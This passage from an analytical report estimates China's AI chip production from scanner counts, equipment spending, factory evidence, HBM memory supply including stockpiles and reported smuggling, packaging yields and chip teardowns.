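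Advertised scanner speeds also have to be reduced to estimate actual output. ASML (2015) announced 275 wafers an hour for the NXT:1980Di, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* gives 330 for a later model. Patel, Ahmad and Xie think the higher figure is based on a low dose, meaning little light per exposure. They halve it to 165, assuming that SMIC uses twice the dose and has the older model. They had also heard that SMIC's first 7nm plant would have 15 immersion scanners by mid-2024.

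The example below uses those 15 scanners. ASML promises in *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* that the machine will be in working order more than 97% of the time, but a working machine may still be waiting for wafers or running tests.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners on the line | 15 | Hearsay from 2023 |
| Wafers per hour | 165 | Analysts' estimate, half the advertised maximum |
| Hours in a month | 730 | Calendar |
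| Share of hours in working order | 97% | Manufacturer's claim |
| Share of working hours spent on saleable wafers | 85% | Assumed |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 54 | Manufacturer's 2016 figure |
| **Ceiling, wafers per month** | **about 27,600** | |

That is about 1,840 wafers a month per scanner. In 2023 Patel and colleagues estimated 30,000 wafers a month from the same 15 machines, with 60 exposures per wafer, but this requires every scanner to run every hour of the month. They also reported a rumour that the plant would reach 50,000, which would take 50 exposures per wafer and nearly 230 wafers an hour per scanner, again without stoppages.

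Modest changes to the inputs change the result greatly. With 42 exposures per wafer and the advertised 275 wafers an hour, the ceiling for the 15 scanners rises to about 59,000 wafers a month. With 60 exposures and only 60% of working time spent on saleable wafers, it falls to about 17,500. Even an exact count of the scanners on SMIC's advanced lines would therefore hardly help an analyst choose between the published capacity figures, which range from under 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month.

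The number of wafers each scanner can handle also depends on which process SMIC uses. *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) found that SMIC's first 7nm-class process had a transistor density like TSMC's but wider spacing between features, closer to a 10nm process. That version may have needed fewer exposures. The newer N+3 process probably needs more. Jones's 2018 model has 111 masks for a 5nm process without EUV, a third more than for 7nm. If immersion exposures grew in proportion, each scanner would handle about 1,380 wafers a month instead of 1,840. N+3 falls short of a true 5nm process, so the real figure is probably between the two.

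### How many scanners China has

China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, according to AI Futures Project. DUV machines include older "dry" ones without the water layer, and the forecast does not list them separately.

ASML's accounts suggest that most of the 180 could be immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware reported that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects about 130 immersion shipments worldwide in 2026, the same as in 2025. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024. If ASML also shipped 130 immersion scanners that year and China took 41% of them, China would have received about 53, more than the average of 45 a year needed to reach 180 over four years. This check is rough because 41% is a share of revenue, not of machines. China cannot buy EUV machines, which are much more expensive, so its share of immersion scanners was probably higher than its share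 of revenue.

Customs statistics can narrow the estimate only if they separate immersion scanners from other lithography machines. The Dutch figures matter most for scanners. Nikon, the Japanese competitor, sold 11 immersion systems in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

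Japanese trade data can provide a second count of scanners. Every scanner works with a coater track, which spreads light-sensitive resist on the wafer and develops the pattern afterwards. Factories buy the two together because they have to match, and Japan's Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for tracks in 2022. If Japan shipped many more immersion-grade tracks to China than the Netherlands shipped scanners, the difference would suggest that some scanners came from somewhere else.

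China also had a large stock of equipment before the recent buying. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) gives a total that combines lithography machines with measuring instruments, so it cannot be used in the formula. TMTPost also reported that the products ASML could no longer ship to China in 2024 made up only 10 to 15% of its 2023 sales there, so new export controls had not affected most of the trade.

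The equipment record doesn't rule out any of the following output figures. At 1,840 wafers a month per scanner, the 20,000 wafers a month that Nikkei Asia's sources treat as the upper limit of China's output would require 11 scanners. SemiAnalysis's figures for SMIC, 45,000 at the end of 2025 and 60,000 for 2026, would require 25 and 33 scanners. SMIC alone had "well over 30" advanced immersion scanners from ASML in 2023, with more on order, according to Patel, Ahmad and Xie. China's reported goal of 100,000 wafers a month would require about 54, less than a third of the 180 if those are mostly immersion machines.

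### Estimates from equipment spending

Analysts also track spending on chipmaking equipment. China spent a record $49.5 billion on it in 2024, according to figures from the industry association SEMI cited by Tom's Hardware. Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in 2025, put Huawei's share at $7.3 billion, about 15% of the total. They say Huawei bought almost no equipment in 2022 but was the world's fourth-largest buyer two years later.

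The $7.3 billion figure first appeared in a SemiAnalysis report in autumn 2024, before the year had ended, so it was partly a forecast. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 article's description of Huawei's purchases as "over $9B". A 27% rise to $7.3 billion implies about $5.7 billion in 2023, or $13 billion over the two years. The lower figure may leave out some of the plants or some of the purchases.

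Estimating wafer capacity from equipment spending also requires the equipment cost per unit of capacity, which is uncertain. If equipment for 1,000 wafers a month of 7nm-class capacity costs $250 million (an assumed figure), Huawei's 2024 spending would equip about 29,000 wafers a month, more than Nikkei Asia's sources give for the whole country. But Huawei also bought machines to take apart and copy, and some of its plants are for memory or less advanced chips, so only part of the money went into lines that could make Ascend dies.

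### Why scanners give a ceiling and not a count

Most of China's immersion scanners print chips other than AI chips. Memory makers use many of them. CXMT, the country's main producer of DRAM (ordinary working memory), may be starting 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and it also prints its finest layers with immersion multi-patterning. If each wafer took ten immersion exposures (an invented number), CXMT would need about 35 scanners, more than SMIC needs for 60,000 advanced wafers a month. Factories making 28nm chips also use immersion scanners.

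The buyer's stated purpose does little to separate these uses. Patel, Ahmad and Xie allege that SMIC bought machines "for 28nm" and then used them for 7nm. They point out that most etching, cleaning and measuring equipment suits both processes, so the buyer's claim is plausible but hard for a supplier to check. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* explains that laboratory examination of a chip shows its materials and shapes but cannot identify the machines that made it.

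Some chipmaking machines are not yet in use. Patel and colleagues describe how Chinese companies stockpile equipment before export controls take effect. The United States usually announces its controls in advance and exempts Dutch and Japanese suppliers, whose governments impose their own controls months later or not at all, so Chinese buyers can order years' worth of equipment in the gap. A surge in imports may therefore lead to new capacity next year, or the equipment may sit in storage. Capacity can also keep growing after imports fall. China's share of ASML's system sales fell to 33% in 2025 and 20% in 2026, but SMIC could keep expanding for a while with scanners it already owns.

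Trade records can also undercount equipment imports. According to Patel and colleagues, Dutch and Japanese rules do not restrict re-exports the way American rules do, so a machine can reach China through a third country, and the exporter's customs office would record the wrong destination. They mention a "possible diversion" of more than $30 billion of equipment imports, but don't explain how they arrived at the figure. If it is roughly right, records of who bought a machine are weak evidence of who is using it.

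A scanner's performance can change after delivery. Chinese factories have upgraded installed ASML scanners with reverse-engineered and grey-market parts, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware, so a scanner sold as one model may now perform like a better one. But a scanner without spare parts eventually stops working. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink has said that the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with export-controlled American parts. The MATCH Act, a bill that had cleared a committee of the US House of Representatives by summer 2026 but had no floor vote scheduled, would ban servicing of immersion scanners in China. ASML's promise of 97% working time depends on full servicing, so the ceiling on chip output would start to fall if the bill became law. How fast it fell would depend on how well Chinese engineers could keep the scanners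 running.

The early estimates may have been too high. In 2023 Patel, Ahmad and Xie thought SMIC's first 7nm plant could easily make 30,000 wafers a month, with a larger plant to follow. If Nikkei Asia's sources are right that the whole country was still below 20,000 a month in early 2026, the scanners were fewer or slower than expected, or were used for other work.

Equipment data has the advantage of coming earlier than the other evidence. A plant has to receive its scanners before it can start wafers, and Patel, Ahmad and Xie expected SMIC's plant to need a few more quarters after installation to reach full output. Going from wafer to finished chip takes about five more months, so an outsider who sees a delivery has perhaps a year's warning before the chips appear.

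### Scanners made in China

In July 2026, *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* in The Information reported, citing two people, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners. A source then told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, so "mass production" overstates the scale. Five machines are under 4% of what ASML ships in a year.

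The first scanners are due at SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which will test them on production lines before using them for volume output. The scanners reportedly print 28nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7nm with multi-patterning. Aishengna has not published their speed or overlay (how precisely one exposure lines up with the last), both of which matter a great deal for multi-patterning.

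The closest comparison for their speed is ASML's NXT:1950i, from around 2009. The Financial Times compared that model to a related Chinese prototype, which SMIC has been testing since September 2025. Raaijmakers (2021) gives the NXT:1950i's throughput as 175 wafers an hour. Halving this for a realistic dose, as for the ASML machines above, and keeping the other inputs the same gives just under 1,000 wafers a month per scanner. The 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 would then add about 24,000 wafers a month, which is more than Nikkei Asia's sources say China makes now.

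That figure is very optimistic. It assumes that new Chinese machines break down as rarely as mature ASML ones, that Aishengna meets its targets and that the overlay is good enough for a 7nm process. But the Chinese scanners could raise advanced output even if they never print the finest layers. SMIC could use them for easier layers or for 28nm wafers and move its ASML machines to the critical layers of advanced chips.

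AI Futures Project expects large-scale use at 7nm to take much longer. Its forecast, published a month before the news about Aishengna, is based on how long the same steps took elsewhere. The forecasters consider the Chinese prototype of 2025 comparable to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight years to get from those to a machine capable of 7nm, and TSMC began commercial 7nm production three years after that. Adding these times to 2025 gives 2033 for a Chinese machine capable of 7nm and 2036 for commercial production. A second calculation, based on the age of the whole industry, gives 2032 to 2038. The forecast relies on a single company's history, and China can copy solutions that ASML had to discover, hire ASML's former engineers and take its machines apart. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

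An analyst who relies on Dutch exports to count China's new scanners would miss every domestic machine, and this is a problem even before those machines work well. As a rough guess, China imports 20% of ASML's 130 immersion shipments, or about 26 scanners a year. Five domestic machines would be a sixth of the scanners added in 2026. If imports stayed level and Aishengna delivered 20 in 2027, the domestic share would be over 40%.

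The domestic machines still depend on foreign supplies, and data on those imports could partly replace the lost record. Some critical parts come from Japan. Each scanner also needs a coater track and immersion-grade resist, and Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for that resist. Resist could be even more informative than machines, because a factory uses it up with every exposure, while a scanner in a warehouse uses none. Over a few years, imports of immersion resist should follow how much printing China's factories do, though they would not separate AI chips from memory, and stockpiling would make the timing less certain.

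### Factories seen from outside

Scanners are housed in chip factories, which are large and easy to spot. A satellite image can show that a plant exists and how big it is, and a series of images can show when construction began and whether new halls are going up. A factory surrounded by finished cooling towers, gas tanks and an electrical substation is much closer to production than an empty shell.

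Construction permits and environmental filings may include a plant's planned floor area, water use and production capacity, but a company that wants to hide the plant's purpose can describe it vaguely. Actual power and water use are better evidence of current activity, because a cleanroom full of running machines uses a lot of both around the clock, but outsiders can rarely get meter readings for a single plant.

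An analyst can estimate a factory's capacity by comparing its cleanroom area with that of a known plant. If the known plant starts 40,000 wafers a month, a new one with half the cleanroom area could start about 20,000, provided that it makes the same kind of chip. An advanced wafer goes through many more steps than a 28nm one, so a cleanroom of the same size can process fewer of them a month. The analyst can't tell from the roof which kind the factory makes.

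Huawei's plants show how uncertain estimates from equipment and factory sites can be. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of factories behind shell companies, with very large new cleanrooms under construction. SiCarrier, an equipment maker widely linked to Huawei, had recently raised $2.8 billion. They say the money is paying for factories that will work only for Huawei and employ Huawei's staff, and they believe Huawei owns and operates them. Some of these factories are not under export controls, so they can legally buy foreign machines under names that don't mention Huawei.

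Future output is much less clear. Patel and colleagues cite reports that the factories' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026. This can hardly mean SMIC's total output, which is equivalent to about 470,000 large wafers a month. It might mean the output of SMIC's advanced lines. But at the assumed cost of $250 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity, SiCarrier's $2.8 billion would equip only about 11,000 wafers a month, so most of the money would have to come from elsewhere. According to the same article, SMIC was making all of Huawei's high-volume chips in September 2025. The buildings and purchases were therefore known before the plants had produced chips in quantity, and neither could show whether the first product would be an Ascend die, a phone processor or memory.

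Analysts can't always tell from a factory building how advanced its chips are. SMIC's plants were publicly known, but outsiders learned that the company had a 7nm-class process only when TechInsights examined a chip from a Bitcoin-mining machine in 2022.

### Whether an advanced plant could stay hidden

Even a small undeclared plant could matter. To start 10,000 wafers a month, it would need six scanners at the rate in the example above, or eight for a process as demanding as 5nm. That is 3 or 4% of the scanners China imported from 2021 to 2024, which is well within the error of any outside count.

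At the yield assumed earlier for the Ascend 950, each of those wafers has enough good dies for 25 packages, and 80% of packages work. The plant could therefore supply the logic dies for 2.4 million chips a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds in 2026. If the defect density were twice as high, the plant could still supply dies for about 860,000 chips a year. Huawei would also need memory for all of these chips, which may be harder to get than six scanners.

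The plant would also need etching and deposition machines, coater tracks, resist, spare parts, a large power supply and engineers who know how to run a 7nm-class process. Each leaves some trace. Servicing probably leaves the clearest one, since ASML's engineers know where the machines they maintain are. Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the company is in regular contact with much of its installed fleet. But that contact is weakening in China, where factories increasingly rely on third-party engineers, and a ban on servicing would end it. The MATCH Act would make Chinese scanners less productive and harder to track.

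People can also reveal secret projects, though this can take years. Aishengna was founded in August 2023 with about $1 billion in capital, and a source identified it as the maker of China's scanners almost three years later. In December 2025, Reuters described a prototype EUV light source that had been finished early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on that programme. It is mildly reassuring that both projects became known before they had produced any chips, but nobody can say how many others remain secret.

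A secret factory on a new site seems unlikely to escape notice for more than a few years, because it would need a large building and many people and suppliers. Hiding an advanced line inside a known plant would be much easier. SMIC could move six scanners from 28nm work to 7nm without a new building, permit or import, and the change would not show up in satellite images. An inspector inside the plant might notice it, as might a laboratory that obtained one of the chips.

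## Estimates from memory and packaging supply

A hidden line of scanners could give Huawei millions of logic dies, but an assembler still has to join them to memory before they can do any work. A 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and some packages fail during assembly. The number of finished chips therefore has an upper bound:

*finished chips ≤ packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per package) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per package)*

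Suppose that SMIC makes 10 million good dies for the 910C, as Grunewald's inputs imply, and that Huawei can get 2 million stacks of HBM. The dies would be enough for 5 million packages, but the memory would be enough for only 250,000. If 80% of those packages work, Huawei gets 200,000 chips. It would get the same number if SMIC made only 1 million dies, so an analyst who knows which part is scarcest needs only very rough estimates of the others.

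HBM has probably been the scarcest AI chip component in China since 2025. Patel and colleagues report that in that year's trade talks, China asked the United States to loosen its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Prices also suggest a shortage. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a Shenzhen broker priced one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that the whole chip sells for about $20,000. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much for memory if they were short of logic dies to attach it to.

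### Packaging losses

Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Wccftech calculates from this rate that 2 million dies could make up to 1 million 910Cs, of which about 750,000 would work. Epoch AI uses a slightly higher survival rate, 80%. It counts the memory in a failed package as lost, so each failed 910C wastes two logic dies and eight memory stacks.

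Packaging capacity can also limit chip output. Asia Times reports that China has a large market presence and sophisticated technology in packaging, and that US controls have had little effect there, so packaging is less likely to be the tightest limit. But its capacity is also harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes quarterly estimates of the logic wafers, packaging and HBM used in accelerators, but only for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

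### The foreign stockpile

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM, with full compliance due by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between the announcement and that deadline, and 11.4 million in all. They estimate that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Most of the Samsung memory was HBM2E, an older generation, in 16 GB stacks of eight memory dies each.

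Epoch AI treats this stockpile like a bank balance and subtracts the memory that Huawei used in late 2024 and in 2025.

| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign HBM in China at the end of 2024 | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs, four stacks each | −1.2 |
| Used in 610,000 910Cs, eight stacks each | −4.9 |
| Lost in failed packages, at 80% packaging yield | −1.5 |
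| **Left at the start of 2026** | **2.8** |

Huawei had used about 7.6 million stacks by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would fill 350,000 packages for the 910C, of which 280,000 would work.

The remainder is much less certain than the total because it is the difference between two large numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* assigns all 13 million stacks to Huawei, which would leave 5.4 million, enough for 540,000 chips. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, it would have enough left for only 150,000 chips. Packaging yield affects the estimate twice, because a lower yield means that Huawei has already used more memory and will get fewer chips from what is left. Lowering the yield from Epoch AI's 80% to CSIS's 75% reduces the estimate from 280,000 chips to 215,000.

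The estimates also depend on when Huawei started drawing on the stockpile. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all of those chips used memory from the 13 million stacks, Huawei would have used nearly all of its 80% share by the end of 2025, leaving enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. Epoch AI subtracts only the memory used in late 2024 and 2025, presumably because earlier chips used memory from earlier purchases. This could explain why Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out around the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that it will last into 2026.

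Patel and colleagues say that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That figure assumes eight stacks per chip and no packaging losses. At an 80% packaging yield, the same stacks would be enough for 1.3 million.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI estimates smuggling from the monthly revenue reports of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that have allegedly helped move restricted HBM into China. It counts any revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled HBM, converts that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumes that 80% of the memory goes to Huawei.

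For 2025, this gives enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used this memory in 2025 and saved an equal amount from its stockpile, which raises the 2026 supply from 280,000 chips to 430,000. The estimated smuggled memory for 2026 is enough for 80,000 950DTs with 96 GB each. At an 80% packaging yield, these figures imply that the distributors had about $450 million of excess revenue in 2025 and will have about $180 million in 2026.

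Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte could be far off. A stack of HBM3E holds 24 or 36 GB, so the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 is $110 to $170 per gigabyte, around ten times as much. At that price, $180 million would buy enough memory for about 10,000 chips instead of 80,000. This is an extreme case, because the broker's price is from late 2026 and includes the smugglers' costs and profits, which the distributors never receive. Epoch AI's figure fits the several hundred dollars per stack that the broker remembers from a year earlier.

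Rising memory prices can also look like smuggling. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that the average price of CXMT's memory rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters from mid-2025, so it more than quadrupled. A distributor that sold a constant amount of ordinary memory could report a similar jump in revenue. Epoch AI's method would count that jump as smuggled HBM unless the baseline rises with memory prices.

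But the distributors' accounts omit memory that travels by other routes. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that the CoAsia and Faraday channel had closed after they exposed it. Stan describes a different route, in which a smuggler's chip design firm makes processors too weak for any data centre. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own but classify a package by its processor, so the packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers then carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory.

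A customs record of this trade would list only weak processors. Even a correct count of the stacks that cross the border would overstate the number of usable stacks, because many crack or warp when technicians remove them. The Information said the full extent of the smuggling is unclear, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate highly speculative and treats it as a scenario.

Smuggling may soon matter more. Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some customers to find the HBM themselves. If they do, even Huawei's purchasing records would not show the total.

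### How many stacks CXMT can make

Forecasts of Chinese HBM production in 2026 differ by a factor of five. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, while Grunewald's median forecast is about 7 million. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to supply 240,000 950DTs, which takes 1.2 million stacks if each chip has four and 80% of packages work. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the output of XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker that produces a tenth as much. On those assumptions, CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million stacks.

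| Estimate for CXMT in 2026 | Stacks | 910Cs, at eight stacks each | 950DTs, at four stacks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (implied) | 1.4 million | 140,000 | 280,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2 million | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Grunewald | 7 million | 700,000 | 1.4 million |

The table assumes an 80% packaging yield and counts all of CXMT's customers. Patel and colleagues themselves get 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, again apparently without subtracting packaging losses. The last column is more relevant for 2026 because Epoch AI expects Huawei to use Chinese HBM in the 950DT. But that chip needs stacks of at least 24 GB, so a forecast of the number of stacks is hard to convert into chips unless it also gives the stack size.

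Much of the disagreement could be about timing. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, out of 265,000, and will use nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. They model a yield of 35% for the memory dies and 70% for stacking them. If a memory die measures 120 mm² (an assumed figure), a wafer holds about 528 dies. About 185 of them work, which is enough for 23 stacks of eight, of which 16 work.

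If CXMT ran 30,000 HBM wafers a month for all of 2026, it would make about 5.8 million stacks, close to Grunewald's median. But 30,000 is the rate for the end of the year. If output rises steadily from 5,000 wafers a month to 30,000, it averages 17,500, enough for 3.4 million stacks. With Epoch AI's five-month lag, chips made in 2026 use HBM from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. With about 4,000 wafers a month in late 2025, the total falls to about 1.7 million stacks. In Epoch AI's own model, the ramp and the delay together reduce the number of chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Analysts who agree on CXMT's factories and yields could therefore still publish forecasts this far apart.

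Some reports describe a much larger HBM programme at CXMT. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* reports, citing the Korean newspaper ET News, that CXMT plans to convert about 20% of its output to HBM. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) puts this at roughly 60,000 wafers, twice what Wang and colleagues expect by the end of the year. But Borecraft also says CXMT is aiming for mass production at the end of 2026, too late for those wafers to become chips that year.

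As with SMIC, allocation is harder to estimate than total capacity. DIGITIMES expects CXMT to reach 290,000 to 300,000 wafers a month in 2026, and Wang and colleagues expect 350,000 by the end of the year. This difference affects estimates of HBM output much less than whether 9% or 20% of the wafers go to HBM. CXMT has good reasons to prefer the lower share because, according to Wang and colleagues, a wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. The prospectus for CXMT's stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the share to grow because they think the government will push for it.

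News from 2026 favours the lower forecasts. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT has delayed HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, to the second half of the year. In August, The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* said that CXMT had made small quantities of HBM3E and planned to expand production in 2027. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays a Reuters report from late October that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's. The report also said that CXMT would begin limited production within two months.

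Given these dates, even Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 looks high. If CXMT began making HBM in volume only in July 2026, and wafers take five months to become chips, only one month's wafers would be chips by December. At the rates above, those wafers would yield about 300,000 stacks, and Huawei's share would be enough for 45,000 950DTs. Earlier pilot production would add some more.

Some of this news may not be about the memory that Huawei uses. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* notes that Huawei designed the 950 series for its own types of memory, not standard HBM3. CXMT may be making a custom version for Huawei on a different schedule.

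CXMT's accounts may eventually help settle the question. Wang and colleagues expect its revenue to exceed $50 billion in 2026. At $15 per gigabyte, 7 million 24 GB HBM stacks would bring in about $2.5 billion, or 5% of that revenue, while 1.4 million would bring in 1%. In 2025, about 99% of revenue came from ordinary memory. If the next annual report shows the same share, Grunewald's median is probably too high. A larger HBM share would be harder to interpret, because it could come from higher prices as well as more stacks.

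### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up these sources of memory to get its total of 1.5 million Ascends. The H100-equivalents (H100e) in the table use rounded ratings of 0.5 for the 950s and 0.8 for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, including the part saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 344,000 |
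| 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **about 880,000** |

The median of 880,000 H100e is just under 4% of the median of 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The share reaches 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals, and 6% of Nvidia's median would be about 1.4 million H100e.

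Half of the 1.5 million chips, the 750,000 950PRs, come from a production plan reported by Tom's Hardware rather than from a memory count. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT makes enough ordinary memory to support that plan. The total also matches a press report of Huawei's expectations, but the match is weaker confirmation if half of the total is already Huawei's plan. The other 750,000 chips use HBM, and only 240,000 of them use HBM made in China. The stockpile supplies most of the rest, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

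### When memory is not the limit

The 950PR shows how a company can get around a shortage of one part. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast about 300,000 Ascends for 2026 if no more foreign HBM arrived, and more than 5 million if there were enough memory for every logic die. They considered cheaper memory such as LPDDR but called it unsuitable for leading language models and for large-scale use. But the 950PR probably uses memory of this kind. Huawei designed it for the stage in which a model processes its prompt, which depends less on memory bandwidth. The HBM bound may still hold for the 910C and the 950DT, but it no longer covers half of the expected chips.

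A shortage of ordinary memory is unlikely to limit production of the 950PR. At 128 GB per chip and an 80% packaging yield, making 750,000 chips takes 120 million GB. The HBM example above gives about 390 GB per wafer, and a wafer of ordinary memory should hold at least three times as much. The 950PR would then need about 100,000 wafers a year, or around 3% of CXMT's capacity.

Logic dies could still be the tighter limit if SMIC's production is going badly. The low case in the wafer estimates assumes twice the original defect density on the N+3 process. SMIC could then make enough dies for only 650,000 of the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate. Even if all 430,000 910Cs were made, Huawei's total would be about 1.1 million chips instead of 1.5 million.

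Plentiful memory would have a similar effect. If CXMT made 7 million stacks and Huawei got 75% of them, Huawei would have enough memory for about 840,000 more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects. It would then need 4.8 million dies for its 950s, slightly more than the 4.5 million in the low case with the original defect density. Epoch AI says its projections for Chinese HBM become upper bounds if logic dies or packaging run short first.

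### Dies waiting for memory

When memory is short, SMIC can keep making dies that Huawei cannot yet use. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025 and said that not all of them would become chips. Huawei also had more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. If nearly all the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 were single-die 910Bs, its 2024 and 2025 shipments used about 2.5 million dies, including those lost in packaging. That would have left about 2.9 million unused dies at the start of 2026, or 1.7 million if SMIC made only 1.3 million, as in the low case.

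This estimate is rough, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026. But either figure would cover the 1.1 million dies Huawei needs for the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate. SMIC could then use its Ascend wafers for the 950, and Huawei might still have 0.7 to 1.9 million older dies without memory at the end of 2026.

Stored dies can make production figures misleading. According to a press report reprinted by IEEE ComSoc, Huawei's plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 includes dies already in inventory. An analyst who divided 1.6 million by the number of good dies per wafer would therefore overestimate how many wafers SMIC devotes to Ascend. Outsiders are also unlikely to see the stock, since two million 910C dies contain only about a cubic metre of silicon.

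If memory arrived, these dies could become chips much faster than new wafers could. Patel and colleagues give a figure of 7 million stacks from Samsung in December 2024 alone. The same amount today would be enough for 700,000 working 910Cs, or about 560,000 H100e, and would use up 1.75 million stored dies. If Huawei had that many dies in stock, it would not need any new wafers from SMIC to make these chips. Packaging them would take five or six months at the average rate in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, 125,000 chips a month, even if the assembly lines made nothing else.

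## Evidence from teardowns and serial numbers

Many of the dies that Huawei has stored or used came from Taiwan. Outsiders know this because laboratories bought Ascend chips and took them apart. A teardown can show who made a chip's parts and by what process, but it reveals little about how many exist. Analysts can sometimes work out a total from serial numbers, as the Allies did for German tanks in the Second World War.

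### How a teardown works

Engineers begin a teardown by buying the hardware. TechInsights, for example, bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Engineers photograph the exposed die and read any letters on it. Then they cut thin slices through the chip and measure its transistors and wires under an electron microscope.

The markings on a die identify its design. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series* (2026) gives the phone processor's code in its summary as Hi36D0-GFCV100. The same masks print every die of a design, so the code doesn't distinguish one die from another. Packages can also carry a date. In one Huawei phone, Ahmad and Wagner found a CXMT memory package dated week 45 of 2025, or early November. The date shows when an assembler finished the package, but the dies inside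 may be much older.

The dimensions help identify the process. Ahmad and Wagner compared SMIC's N+3 with TSMC's N6 and found the same spacing between transistor gates, 57 nm. The spacing of the finest wires is 32.5 nm on N+3 and about 40 nm on N6. These measurements come from a handful of cuts, and one cut that seemed to show an unusual logic design had actually hit a block of memory.

A photograph of a chip's layout is weaker evidence of which foundry made it. Tom's Hardware published die photographs of the Ascend 910B and attributed the chip to SMIC, but TechInsights found that the 910B it bought contained a TSMC die. The number and arrangement of cores show what Huawei designed, and either foundry could have made it.

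### Foreign parts in the Ascend 910C

TechInsights also took apart the 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies. The firm found an older type of HBM, made by Samsung in one sample and by SK Hynix in another, so a teardown of only one of those two chips would have missed a supplier.

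In April 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. It concluded that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies in both products.

TSMC responded to the 910C findings by saying that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, according to Notebookcheck. That is consistent with Huawei using up old stock, but it doesn't prove that deliveries had stopped, because a later batch from the same masks would look identical.

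### How many dies TSMC made

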